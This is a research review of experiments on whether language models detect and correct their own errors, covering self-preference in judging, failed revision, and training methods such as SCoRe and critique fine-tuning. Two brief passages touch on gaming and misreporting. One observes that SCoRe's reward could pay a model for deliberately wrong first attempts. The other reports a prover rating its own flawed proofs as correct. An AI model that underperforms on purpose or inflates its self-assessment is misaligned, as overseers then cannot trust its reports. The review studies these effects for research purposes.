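A model can look lenient towards its own work when its errors are hard to see. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 proofs for olympiad problems, and mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps. The three models then checked their own and one another's proofs. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in either of the other models' proofs. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's result may reflect how hard its errors are to find rather than leniency towards itself. All three models caught errors most easily in the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs.

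Gemini's verdicts on correct steps are harder to explain this way. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs, but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini may have applied a more lenient standard to its own text, or it may have followed its own arguments more easily.

Leniency can play no part when software decides whether a model's program passes a test. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models solve 200 competitive programming problems and write tests for the solutions, each consisting of an input and the expected output. The models' solutions passed the models' own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests. When the models supplied only random inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the gap shrank to at most five points.

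A model that misreads a problem can easily put the same mistake into both its program and its expected output, so the program passes the test. Some of the 40 points may instead be because tests whose output a model can work out directly are likely to be simple. The researchers also found that a model's failed solutions tended to fail the same tests, while people's failures were much more varied. Asking the same model to try again is therefore unlikely to expose a misunderstanding it repeats every time.

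### A model's own trivia answers and somebody else's

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both sensitivity and criterion. They tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model gave a short answer without any working. They then showed it the answer again and had it reply "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct.

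For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o also wrote three wrong answers. One was plausible, one was on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one came from an unrelated subject. The prompt introduced them as "the candidate's answer". Gemma's own answers served as the baseline and were apparently introduced the same way, so the answers being compared should differ in who wrote them, but little or not at all in who the prompt said wrote them.

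Kumaran and colleagues treat "correct" as the signal to detect, so a negative criterion in their paper means the model is more willing to accept. The table reverses the sign so that a positive c means a bias against objecting, as in the first section. Reversing the sign does not change sensitivity.

| Answer being judged | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ | c | c + d′/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59 | 1.78 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
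| Plausible foil | 31 | 2.57 | 0.78 | 2.1 |
| Clearly wrong foil | 11 | 3.07 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Unrelated foil | 2 | 5.08 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

Gemma was less sensitive to its own errors than to any of the foils, and it appears to apply a far more lenient criterion to its own answers. One passage of the paper describes the bias towards acceptance as specific to the model's own answers, while another attributes it to how hard the answers are to judge.

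The last column supports the explanation based on difficulty. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between sound and faulty answers, which moves when the faulty answers become more obvious. Adding half of d′ gives the threshold's distance from the average sound answer instead. This distance is about 2 for Gemma's own answers and for the first two kinds of foil, and larger for the unrelated ones. Gemma therefore seems to have needed about as much evidence to object to its own answers as to the foils, but the wrong answers differed in how much evidence they supplied.

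The calculation relies on how often Gemma accepted right answers. The foils provide little evidence about that because GPT-4o generated them as wrong answers, and at most 8% turned out to be right.

The lower sensitivity also does not show that Gemma has particular trouble judging its own work. Its own wrong answers came only from questions it had got wrong, but it judged foils for all the questions, including those it had answered correctly. It answered 75.5% of the full set of 7,227 questions correctly, so most of the foils probably concerned facts it knew. Its own answer was also the one it had found most likely, and a foil from GPT-4o would rarely be as plausible to it. A fair comparison would use only the questions Gemma got wrong, with foils it found as plausible as its own answers.

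Gemma's bias towards accepting its own answers also depended on the task. When the researchers repeated the test on the 3,395 "neutral" items in MNLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, Gemma was slightly more inclined to object than to accept (c = −0.15 in the table's convention).

### Accepting a fix that a program has checked

When two critics judge identical text, neither has easier errors to find. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, applied this idea to corrections. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a particular word. The experiment had four steps:

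1. A model wrote a draft that broke at least one instruction, according to the program.
2. The researchers generated small edits and kept one that the program certified as repairing a broken instruction without breaking another.
3. The author accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation in which it had written the draft.
4. A different model saw the same draft and edit in a new conversation, with no mention of who had written the draft.

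Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the certified fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 2.7. If models defended their own drafts, the difference would be positive. Taken at face value, the interval allows models to be at most 2.7 points more likely than others to reject fixes to their own drafts, but up to 12.9 points less likely. Guey and Bougault caution that their sample is too small to rule out effects below about 13 points.

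The comparison has another weakness, because the author and the other model differ in general strictness as well as in authorship.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author (%) | Rejected by another model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4 | 43.6 |

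The four author models rejected fixes at nearly the same rate, while the rate for the other models varied fivefold. Llama's gap of −28.2 points therefore reflects the models it was compared with more than Llama itself. The overall gap of −5.1 points has the same problem. If the comparison models were 10 points stricter than the author models for reasons unrelated to authorship, this gap would hide a 4.9-point reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault recommend having all the non-author models judge every draft, which would show how strict each model usually is.

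Even much newer models differ widely in how strict they are. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code that they and the others had written. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. If a study compares a model's reviews of its own code with those of only one other model, the first model could therefore look lenient or harsh toward its own work depending on which reviewer the researchers picked.

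Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because frontier models rarely fail IFEval's instructions, so the result may not apply to frontier models. It also doesn't apply to revising an argument or a style, where opinions about quality can differ more. Every fix in the experiment was good, so a model that accepted all edits without reading them would have scored perfectly. The fix also shows the model where the error is, so a model could accept a correction to an error it had failed to notice.

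When authors rejected a fix, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were objections to the edit, and one was a preference for the original. Some objections were reasonable. One author complained that an edit had inserted the required name into a limerick but ruined its rhyme scheme, which the program did not check. However, a model defending its draft could also produce a plausible objection, so the stated reasons are weak evidence of why it rejected the fix.

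### Whether noticing an error leads to a better answer

Huang and colleagues published their well-known result on failed self-correction in 2024. That year, Tyen and colleagues argued that the difficulty was finding mistakes, because models could often correct an error once shown where it was. If finding mistakes were the only difficulty, a model that noticed its errors should improve.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested separately whether models notice errors and whether they correct them. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered questions and then reconsidered their answers. In one task, MalAlgoQA, the model had to choose which of four lines of reasoning would lead to a given answer to a mathematics question. In another, it had to guess a film reviewer's rating out of ten from the text of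 the review.

On MalAlgoQA, the models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. Yet their accuracy hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's went from 82.9% to 81.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 94.8% to 95.3%.

A little algebra shows how both can be true. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, and let w and r be the shares of wrong and right answers that the model changes. Let s be the share of changed wrong answers that become right. On a multiple-choice question, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so

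change in accuracy = (1 − p)ws − pr

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes five of its 20 wrong answers (25%) and four of its 80 right ones (5%). If a third of the changed wrong answers become right, it gains fewer than two right answers and loses four. To break even, the percentage of wrong answers it changes would have to be 12 times the percentage of right ones. For a model as accurate as DeepSeek-R1, that ratio would have to be about 44, even if the model repaired 41% of the wrong answers it changed. A strong model therefore has to detect its errors very well for revision to improve its accuracy.

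In a further experiment, the researchers told the model whether its first answer was right, so it did not have to judge that itself. They call this the oracle condition. The table gives percentages for four of the five models on MalAlgoQA.

| Model | First answer right | After self-revision | After the oracle's hint | Wrong answers corrected with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1 |
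| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3%, so Mistral and Llama did considerably worse than guessing. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the questions a model gets wrong probably include those with another tempting wrong option. Even so, knowing that an answer was wrong was clearly not enough to correct it. The models weren't told where their reasoning had failed, so this doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues. Much of the oracle's benefit came from stopping the models from changing right answers to wrong ones; they kept at least 97% of their right answers.

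The role label cannot explain why self-revision failed here. The printed prompts call the earlier answer "another annotator's" and have no separate wording for a model's own answer, so the models received their own work as somebody else's. This should reduce any leniency due to attribution, but the models still didn't improve. They also changed other models' answers more often than their own. Since the prompt described both in the same way, agreement with the content is a more likely cause than a bias toward their own work.

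Reconsidering the film reviews moved all five models' ratings further from the true ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06. The prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree, caused part of this harm. A neutral prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Human annotators improved under the same procedure, from 83.0% to 88.0% on MalAlgoQA, and their film ratings also became more accurate.

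Newer models did no better on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tao and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without new information. That is too strong as a general rule, because a quick answer doesn't always use everything the model has learned. On TISER, a test of reasoning about time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher when it reconsidered its answers (54.8%) than when it answered afresh (53.0%). The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives a clearer counterexample, since Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% without outside help. The first prompt had forbidden reasoning and the second answers often contained some, so the gain may have come more from extra reasoning than from checking.

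In the main experiment, Gemma approved 68% of its wrong answers. When it rejected one, it changed the answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. A probe trained on the model's activations just after the answer did slightly better, ranking a successful change above an unsuccessful one about 61% of the time.

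If a model approves its own errors, repeated checking can entrench them. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered a question, judged its answer and used that judgment to answer again. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model, while fewer than 6% had been corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

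A review's benefit also depends on how much checking the model did while writing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review had opposite effects for Codex GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The proposed explanation is that Claude, which took 86 seconds per task compared with 39 for Codex, had already caught most of what a review could find.

### Sensitivity, criterion and failure to repair

Some figures on self-review cover only faulty work, so they cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written that contained provable security flaws, and flagged 70 of them. The models could evidently recognize many of the flaws they had introduced, unless they would have flagged safe programs just as readily.

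In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models rewrote old code in a modern style and then checked whether the new code behaved the same as the old. They approved 31.7% of 262 faulty rewrites. Five models missed almost none of their own errors and five missed between 20% and 100%, so an average can hide large differences between models. The model that missed all of its errors may have been lenient with its own code, lenient with any code, or unable to detect the faults.

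The experiments with more controls can be sorted as follows.

| Experiment | Sensitivity | Criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images (Jin and colleagues) | Very low for the model's own answers | Looks more lenient for its own answers, but agreement could explain it | Errors rarely corrected over five rounds |
| Trivia (Kumaran and colleagues) | Lower for its own errors, which were also harder | Threshold about the same for its own answers and most foils | About a third of changes to wrong answers succeeded |
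| Certified fixes (Guey and Bougault) | Not measured | No detectable reluctance to accept corrections | Fix supplied by the researchers |
| Reconsidered answers (Tao and colleagues) | Some ability to detect errors on multiple-choice questions, little on film ratings | Own and other answers described alike, so no test of the label | Often failed even when the model knew its answer was wrong |

None of these experiments showed a model accepting a wrong answer in its own text and rejecting the same answer in someone else's. The closest evidence comes from pairwise judging experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, where three large models still favoured their own wrong answers over substitutes that gave the same wrong answer. The explanations differed, however, and the models may have found their own more convincing. A decisive test would also keep the explanation the same, so that only the label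 or the model's memory of having written the text could make a difference.

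## Which training text teaches a model to correct itself

To find out which training text makes a model good or bad at correcting itself, researchers have to change the text and train again, because testing a finished model cannot show this. They have tried solutions that contain a mistake and its correction, critiques of supplied answers, and a model's own failed attempts.

### Three ways to write the same correction

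The error 5 × 16 = 96 could appear in training text in at least three ways.

| Kind of example | Sample | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor correction | Ana writes, "5 × 16 = 96." Ben replies, "Check that. 5 × 10 is 50 and 5 × 6 is 30, so it's 80." | Ana's error and Ben's correction |
| Self-correction | Ana writes, "5 × 16 = 96. No, 5 × 10 is 50 and 5 × 6 is 30, so it's 80." | The error and the correction, in one voice |
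| Critique of a supplied answer | The prompt contains the question and the answer "96". The critique reads, "5 × 10 is 50 and 5 × 6 is 30, so the product is 80. The answer is wrong." | Only the critique |

Text in which a tutor corrects a student should teach a model to object after another speaker makes an error. To correct its own errors this way, the model would have to object while the same speaker is still talking.

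A model trained on examples of self-correction doesn't have to transfer a skill from critiquing others to critiquing itself. But the errors in those examples have to resemble the ones the model will make, and the training also gives it practice at making them.

Critique examples avoid that practice, because the wrong answer is in the prompt and doesn't count towards the loss. To correct itself, a model trained on them would still have to critique what it had just written without being asked, and then act on the result.

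### Pretraining on mistakes and immediate corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on self-corrections. They generated word problems with a program, which let them control every error. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in several schools, and the solution calculates them one at a time. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known.

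The researchers inserted false starts of this kind into the solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability of up to 50%, they added the beginning of a definition for a quantity that could not be calculated yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The correct step came next. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained with false starts had fewer problems in their training data.

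The table gives accuracy in per cent on the longest test problems, which needed more operations than any in training. The models in the last three rows trained first on error-free solutions, then on solutions with a 20% rate of false starts.

| Training text | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 78.3 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| False starts, 20% rate | 88.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
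| False starts, 50% rate | 94.5 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| Corrections added later, smallest LoRA | 59.4 | 70.3 | 85.2 |
| Corrections added later, best LoRA | 78.3 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Corrections added later, full training | 88.6 | 96.3 | 96.9 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. It barely helped at best, and the smallest version made the model much worse. Training the whole model worked but doubled the total number of training tokens, and the result was no better than training on corrections from the start for the same total. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections should be part of pretraining.

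This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, in which fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces greatly reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B. A likely explanation is that Llama's original training text included some self-corrections, so fine-tuning could bring out a skill it partly had. The models pretrained on error-free solutions had no such examples to learn from. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) offers some support for this explanation, since it finds signs of reflection throughout ordinary pretraining. In one example, a partly trained OLMo-2 model with 32 billion parameters got a coding question wrong. It was then given its own reasoning again, followed by "Wait,", and wrote that it thought it had made a mistake.

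Models of protein sequences show a similar difference between early and late training. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025), pretrained models used the marker for reconsidering a prediction, but fine-tuned models never did. The version trained with the most errors kept its original prediction about two thirds of the times it reconsidered one.

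Training the models on errors did little harm. Suppose a step has two valid continuations and eight invalid ones, and half the training examples begin with an invalid one. Each valid continuation then has a probability of 25%, and each invalid one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation will choose a valid one. With a 20% rate of false starts in training, the models made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem in testing. Leaving the errors out of the loss made little difference to accuracy.

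This argument depends on learners making different errors. If most learners share one misconception, the resulting wrong answer can become the most probable continuation. This may partly explain why Sonkar and colleagues found that training on students' turns made a model less accurate.

Ye and colleagues also tried adding an error detector to a model trained only on error-free solutions. The detector was a small probe, trained on the model's activations to predict whether a quantity could be calculated yet. The model retried a step whenever the probe predicted that it couldn't. On one set of 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on corrections raised it to about 95%. They take this as evidence that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting it.

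However, the detector detected only about 60% of the steps where the model had gone wrong, even though it was right 99% of the time overall. A perfect detector improved the results considerably, so missed errors explain at least part of why the gain was small.

The accuracy figures also don't show how the corrections helped. A model could have used the "go back" marker to recover from its false starts, or it could have learned from the examples which steps to avoid. The errors were also of one simple kind, and each was corrected before any later step built on it, which is easier than correcting a bad assumption twenty lines later.

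Real text rarely includes such corrections, so the researchers also tried a crude substitute. They took the beginning of a later step in a correct solution, inserted it too early, and marked it as a mistake. With these errors at a 10% rate, average accuracy was 95.5%, close to the result with properly constructed errors. At a 50% rate, it fell to 74.6%, well below that of the model trained without errors.

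### Whether learning to critique others is enough

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques of supplied answers. They took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. It judged about 56% of them correct. The training objective was to maximise

log P(c | x, y)

where x is the question, y the supplied answer and c the critique. The trained model then answered new questions directly, without critiquing anything.

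For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 37.8% before training. Training on the original answers lowered it to 35.1%, while training on only the answers that GPT-4o had judged correct raised it to 40.4%. Training on answers written by GPT-4o raised it to 50.4%, and training on GPT-4o's critiques raised it to 57.1%. The last comparison matters most because GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text. Training on shorter critiques still raised accuracy to 55.2%, so length does not explain the difference either.

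This is good evidence that training on critiques helps a model solve problems, but it doesn't show that the model learns to critique its own answers, because a critique also explains how to solve the problem. In the example above, a model could learn to split 16 into 10 and 6 without learning to look for errors in its own answers.

Wang and colleagues tested self-criticism separately, and it did not help. In one method, the model wrote a solution, critiqued it and corrected it in a single reply. In the other, it critiqued the solution in a separate step and started again if it found a fault, up to eight times. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH benchmark and on Minerva-Math, another set of mathematics problems. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens.

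| Temperature | Direct answer (MATH / Minerva) | Critique in the same reply | Critique in a separate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.8 / 38.9 | 77.2 / 36.7 | 77.9 / 38.2 |
| 0.3 | 77.5 / 37.7 | 76.1 / 35.2 | 75.8 / 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 / 34.1 | 73.5 / 34.3 | 74.6 / 34.6 |

Self-critique scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the differences in the other two were tiny. The model both approved wrong solutions and rejected correct ones. When the problem was to find how many pairs can be made from four bowls and four glasses, it approved a solution that gave 1 and, on another occasion, rejected a solution that gave the correct answer of 16.

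The experiment does not compare self-critique before and after training, so training on critiques may have improved it without making it useful. In a sample of 50 of the training critiques, about 20% contained mistakes, such as missing an error or objecting to a correct step.

Training the model on critiques of its own answers didn't help either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.1% after training on GPT-4o's critiques of Qwen's solutions, slightly less than the 57.1% it reached with critiques of the WebInstruct answers. But the test again measured problem-solving, and GPT-4o still wrote the critiques.

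### Why imitating corrections fell short

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured self-correction more directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their models answered each problem twice. Between the attempts, the researchers told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct the error if there was one.

Pair-SFT teaches self-correction by imitation. It pairs a model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems and trains the model to produce the right answer after the wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Flash trained this way improved by only 1.8 points between its first and second attempts on the MATH benchmark. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right eliminated the improvement, because the model learned to leave its answers unchanged.

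Part of the problem was that the wrong answers in the training data stayed fixed while the model changed. As training went on, the model became better at correcting those answers and worse at correcting the ones it now gave.

The programming results also show that a model can evidently get better at correcting another model's work without getting better at correcting its own. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. When Gemini revised its own programs, its second attempt was 3.0 points more accurate than its first before this training, and 1.8 points less accurate afterwards.

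However, the two tests also use different problems, and all the PaLM 2 programs were faulty, so the model could not lose points by changing a correct one. But the share of problems on which it repaired its own program also fell, from 7.9% to 4.3%, so unnecessary changes can't be the whole explanation.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning avoids the fixed set of errors, because the model keeps producing new attempts and receives rewards for them. The ordinary version failed in another way. A model can earn full reward on its training problems by giving the best possible first answer and then changing nothing, and in practice it soon stopped revising. Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to prevent this, with two stages:

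1. The model receives a reward only for the second attempt, and a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to improve on a typical first answer.
2. The model receives rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus for progress between them.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward in the second stage, leaving out a small penalty for drifting, is

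r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, for example, repairing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 2, failing twice earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. Taken literally, this rewards a model for getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

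The next table shows the results as percentages of all problems. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. "Repaired" means that a wrong first attempt became right, and "spoiled" means the reverse.

| Test and training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
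| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Before SCoRe training, the mathematics model's second attempt on MATH scored 11.2 points lower than its first. After training, it scored 4.4 points higher, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model corrected a larger share of its wrong answers, 14.5% compared with nearly 10% before, but it had fewer to correct. For the programming model, most of the improvement on HumanEval came from corrections.

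On MATH, removing the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. Training only for a good first answer gave the highest first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points on the second attempt. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that also process images. Its model first trains on self-correction alone, then on self-correction and first answers together, because training on both from the start held self-correction back.

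### Learning to find errors with the help of an answer key

A right-or-wrong reward indicates that a model's answer was bad, but not where it went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get that information from the model itself by showing it a reference answer, so it can find the flaw by comparing the two solutions.

The training uses two copies of a model. The teacher gets the problem, an attempted solution and the reference answer, while the student gets only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a critique, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The student also receives a reward for a correct verdict. In testing, the student critiques attempts without a reference answer, and the generator revises each attempt until the student accepts it or the generator reaches the round limit.

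The main experiments used Qwen3-8B for both roles, on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. After 20 rounds, accuracy on the easier group was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the group that Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy was 5.5% with the trained verifier, about twice the result with an untrained one. The largest gain was on the hardest science questions, where accuracy was 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

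Training made the verifier better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of those accepted by the trained one were right. Its critiques also improved. To test them separately, the researchers replaced the verdicts with true ones and changed only the feedback. On the easier group, feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over simply stating that the answer was wrong, and feedback from the trained one added another 3.2.

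Training the student to imitate the teacher's critiques brought no gain, although they were the same kind of critique. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student trained this way cannot continue properly once its own critique differs from anything the teacher would have written. Pair-SFT had a similar problem, since its training material did not match what the model itself produced.

The verifier could be a different model from the author. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4% on the easier group, almost matching the 8-billion version. Training on the right kind of errors helped regardless of which model did the checking.

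Training the generator with a verifier's feedback also improved its first attempts. In a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first-attempt score on the easier group rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. As with critique fine-tuning, the generator got better at solving problems, which isn't evidence that it can criticize its own work.

### Training one model as both author and critic

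To build DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues first trained a proof verifier and then turned a copy of it into a proof generator. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call its own proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

This may be a double standard, since the generator began with the verifier's skills, or training it to write proofs may have weakened its ability to check them. Judging a proof at the end of one's own reply is also a different task from judging one in a new prompt, which could also explain the difference. The researchers give no figures for the size of the difference.

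Their solution was to reward honest self-assessment. The reward, for replies in the required format, is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second part is high only if the model's score for its proof matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and assesses it accurately can earn 0.24, while one that rates the same proof perfect earns nothing. After this training, the proofs that the model rated highest were clearly better than its average proof, and repeated rounds of self-checking improved its proofs. When it could not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps.

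Later methods bring solving and judging closer together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and, as a separate task, to judge solutions it has written. Writing eight solutions to a question and judging each one four times takes 40 runs instead of eight. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids the extra runs by having the model write the solution and its verdict in one pass, with a combined reward. The verdict then comes in the model's own turn, where Tsui's models had most trouble noticing errors.

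None of these rewards guarantees that a critique caused an improvement, because a model can ignore the critique and still solve the problem better the second time. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses this by training a separate critic that earns a reward only if it names a real weakness, the model that wrote the text follows the advice, and the text improves in that respect.

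### Prompting, outside feedback and fine-tuning compared

Training is expensive, so it matters how much a prompt or an outside tool could achieve instead. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench, with about 100 questions from each dataset. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across several models. GPQA is a set of difficult four-option science questions.

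| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 86.5 | 75.1 | 18.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no correction | 92.0 | 72.6 | 16.5 |
| Self-Refine (self-critique) | 91.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 19.3 |
| Reflexion with tools | 89.9 | 81.4 | 26.9 |
| RARR (revision using search) | 88.9 | 82.8 | 36.8 |

Reflexion has a model reflect on its failures and try again. In the clearest comparison, the version with outside tools improved the models' performance on GSM8K and MATH, while the version without them made it much worse. This supports the view that models revise more successfully when they receive new information.

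The gains from Self-Refine are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning without correction did just as well. On GPQA, the plain prompt scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the apparent correction was probably recovery from a poor first prompt. Kumar and colleagues, who used a stronger first prompt, found that Self-Refine slightly lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH.

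CorrectBench provides little evidence about fine-tuning because Tie and colleagues compare differently trained models with a single baseline score. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics, for example, reached 84.3% on GSM8K against a baseline of 56.8%, but much of that difference could come from the model it was fine-tuned from.

### A test with matched corpora

The experiments above compare corrections with no corrections, or one training method with another. To test whether it matters who makes the correction, researchers could train models on two collections of text that differ only in that respect.

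The two collections of text would contain the same problems, errors and corrections, in the same order. Where Ben corrects Ana's error in one collection, Ana corrects her own in the other, with her name repeated to keep the length the same. The names would change from document to document, and each speaker would be right as often as wrong, so that the model didn't learn to associate any name with expertise. The researchers would pretrain several copies of a model on each collection, then give all of them the same post-training.

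Researchers would then test each model on errors planted in its own turn, on the same errors in the user's turn, and on its own real mistakes. Each test would also need correct texts, to separate a model's ability to detect errors from its tendency to report them. Testing the models both before and after post-training would show whether post-training removed or created a difference.

| Result | What it would suggest |
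|---|---|
| No difference between the collections on any test | Models learn to correct errors regardless of who corrects them in the text, so tutoring dialogues are not to blame for the blind spot |
| Self-correction text helps in the model's own turn, and the two are equal in the user's turn | Models learn who is supposed to correct whom, as the tutoring explanation predicts |
| Self-correction text helps equally in both turns | It teaches correction better in general, which would not explain a blind spot |
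| Self-correction text helps with planted errors but not with real ones | Models learn to speak up, but lack the knowledge to see their real mistakes |
| Self-correction text leads to more objections to correct text as well | Models have become stricter, not necessarily better at finding errors |

Finding no difference between the two groups would be convincing only if both had clearly learned to correct errors. Comparing them with a third group trained on error-free text could show whether they had. The result might also depend on the training mixture, since a small amount of self-correction in ordinary web text could be enough for a model to correct its own errors using a skill it learned mostly from tutors.

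Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, come close to this comparison. They fine-tuned two models of about 3 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama, on reasoning written either as a conversation between several speakers or as a monologue. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game, rewarding only accuracy and format. The models fine-tuned on conversations improved faster, especially early on.

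Here the model writes the whole conversation within its own reasoning, so when one voice objects to another, the model is objecting to something it has just written. It uses the tutor voice on its own work, which an ordinary chat assistant rarely does. This is therefore weaker evidence for training on text in which speakers correct one another than it first appears. Kim and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning posed and answered questions far more often than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3's, even after accounting for length. A base model also began to question itself when rewarded only for right answers.

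The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the models corrected planted or real errors, and the conversations and monologues did not contain matched mistakes. The conversations may have helped by introducing more ideas, as the researchers propose, rather than by making the models more critical. Still, the result suggests another version of the matched test, in which the model writes both Ana's and Ben's lines within its own turn. If models trained on tutor corrections caught their errors in that dialogue but not in an ordinary answer, they would have the skill to correct themselves but would need to write a second speaker's lines to use it.
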